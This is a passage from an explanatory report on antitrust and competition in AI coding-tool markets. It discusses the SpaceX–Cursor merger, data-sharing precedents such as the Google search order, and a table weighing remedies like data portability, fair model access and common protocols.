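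Regulators didn't stop the deal, which took effect on August 14, 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The Herfindahl index would have given them little reason to stop it. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If Cursor had 12% of the market and SpaceX's own coding assistant had 1%, the increase would be 2 × 12 × 1 = 24 points. SpaceX and Cursor said they were merging to combine one firm's usage data with the other's computing power, but the index doesn't measure the effect of doing so.

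### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have warned in general terms about data in AI markets. In July 2024, a joint statement on generative AI from the EU, UK and US authorities listed large-scale data among the inputs that a few companies might come to control, along with specialised chips, computing power and technical expertise.

The closest precedent for forcing a company to share usage data comes from web search. In September 2025, a US federal judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and records of how users interact with results. Google appealed. The reasoning behind the order resembles the argument that coding tools have a data feedback loop.

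The case for a similar data-sharing order is weaker for coding tools than for search. Copilot lost its lead within a few years, whereas Google had dominated search for well over a decade. Coding sessions can also contain an employer's private code, so sharing them with competing toolmakers could expose far more than sharing search clicks would.

More recently, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they can coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The dispute matters for concentration among toolmakers, though it isn't about data. An agreement among the leading developers could give others time to catch up, or protect the leaders if newcomers had to follow the same limits.

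### Which remedies fit which cause

| If the lead comes from | A remedy that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive usage data | Employers can move their session records to another toolmaker | Old reactions are of limited use for training a new model |
| Computing power | Authorities review long-term computing contracts and mergers between suppliers and toolmakers | Keeping the market open doesn't make processors cheaper |
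| Control of the best models | Developers that also sell coding tools must offer competing tools the same models on fair terms | "The same models" is hard to define if a developer's staff use new ones first |
| Switching costs | Toolmakers use common formats and protocols, so that any agent works in any editor | Toolmakers can reserve their best features for their own agents |
| A better product | None | A lead that began this way may last for other reasons |

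Forcing the leaders to share usage data looks like the wrong place to start. Of the explanations for their lead, data has the least support in the market's history, and GitHub's experience suggests that a company can have access to a great deal of data and still fall behind. Letting employers take their own records with them is a more modest step, and it carries less risk to private code because employers decide who receives it. It would also be useful if data turns out to matter more than it has so far.

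Access to models deserves more attention because many coding tools depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for their best model while competing with them for customers. A rule requiring fair terms would protect the makers of these tools from losing access, whether the supplier's lead came from data, computing power or research skill. It would also reduce the reward for developing a better model, so authorities would need evidence that suppliers were treating competitors unfairly.

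Common formats are cheap, and introducing them doesn't require knowing what caused the lead. JetBrains' editors already support a protocol that lets dozens of agents, including Cursor, work inside them. Such standards are easiest to introduce while most customers are still choosing their first coding agent.
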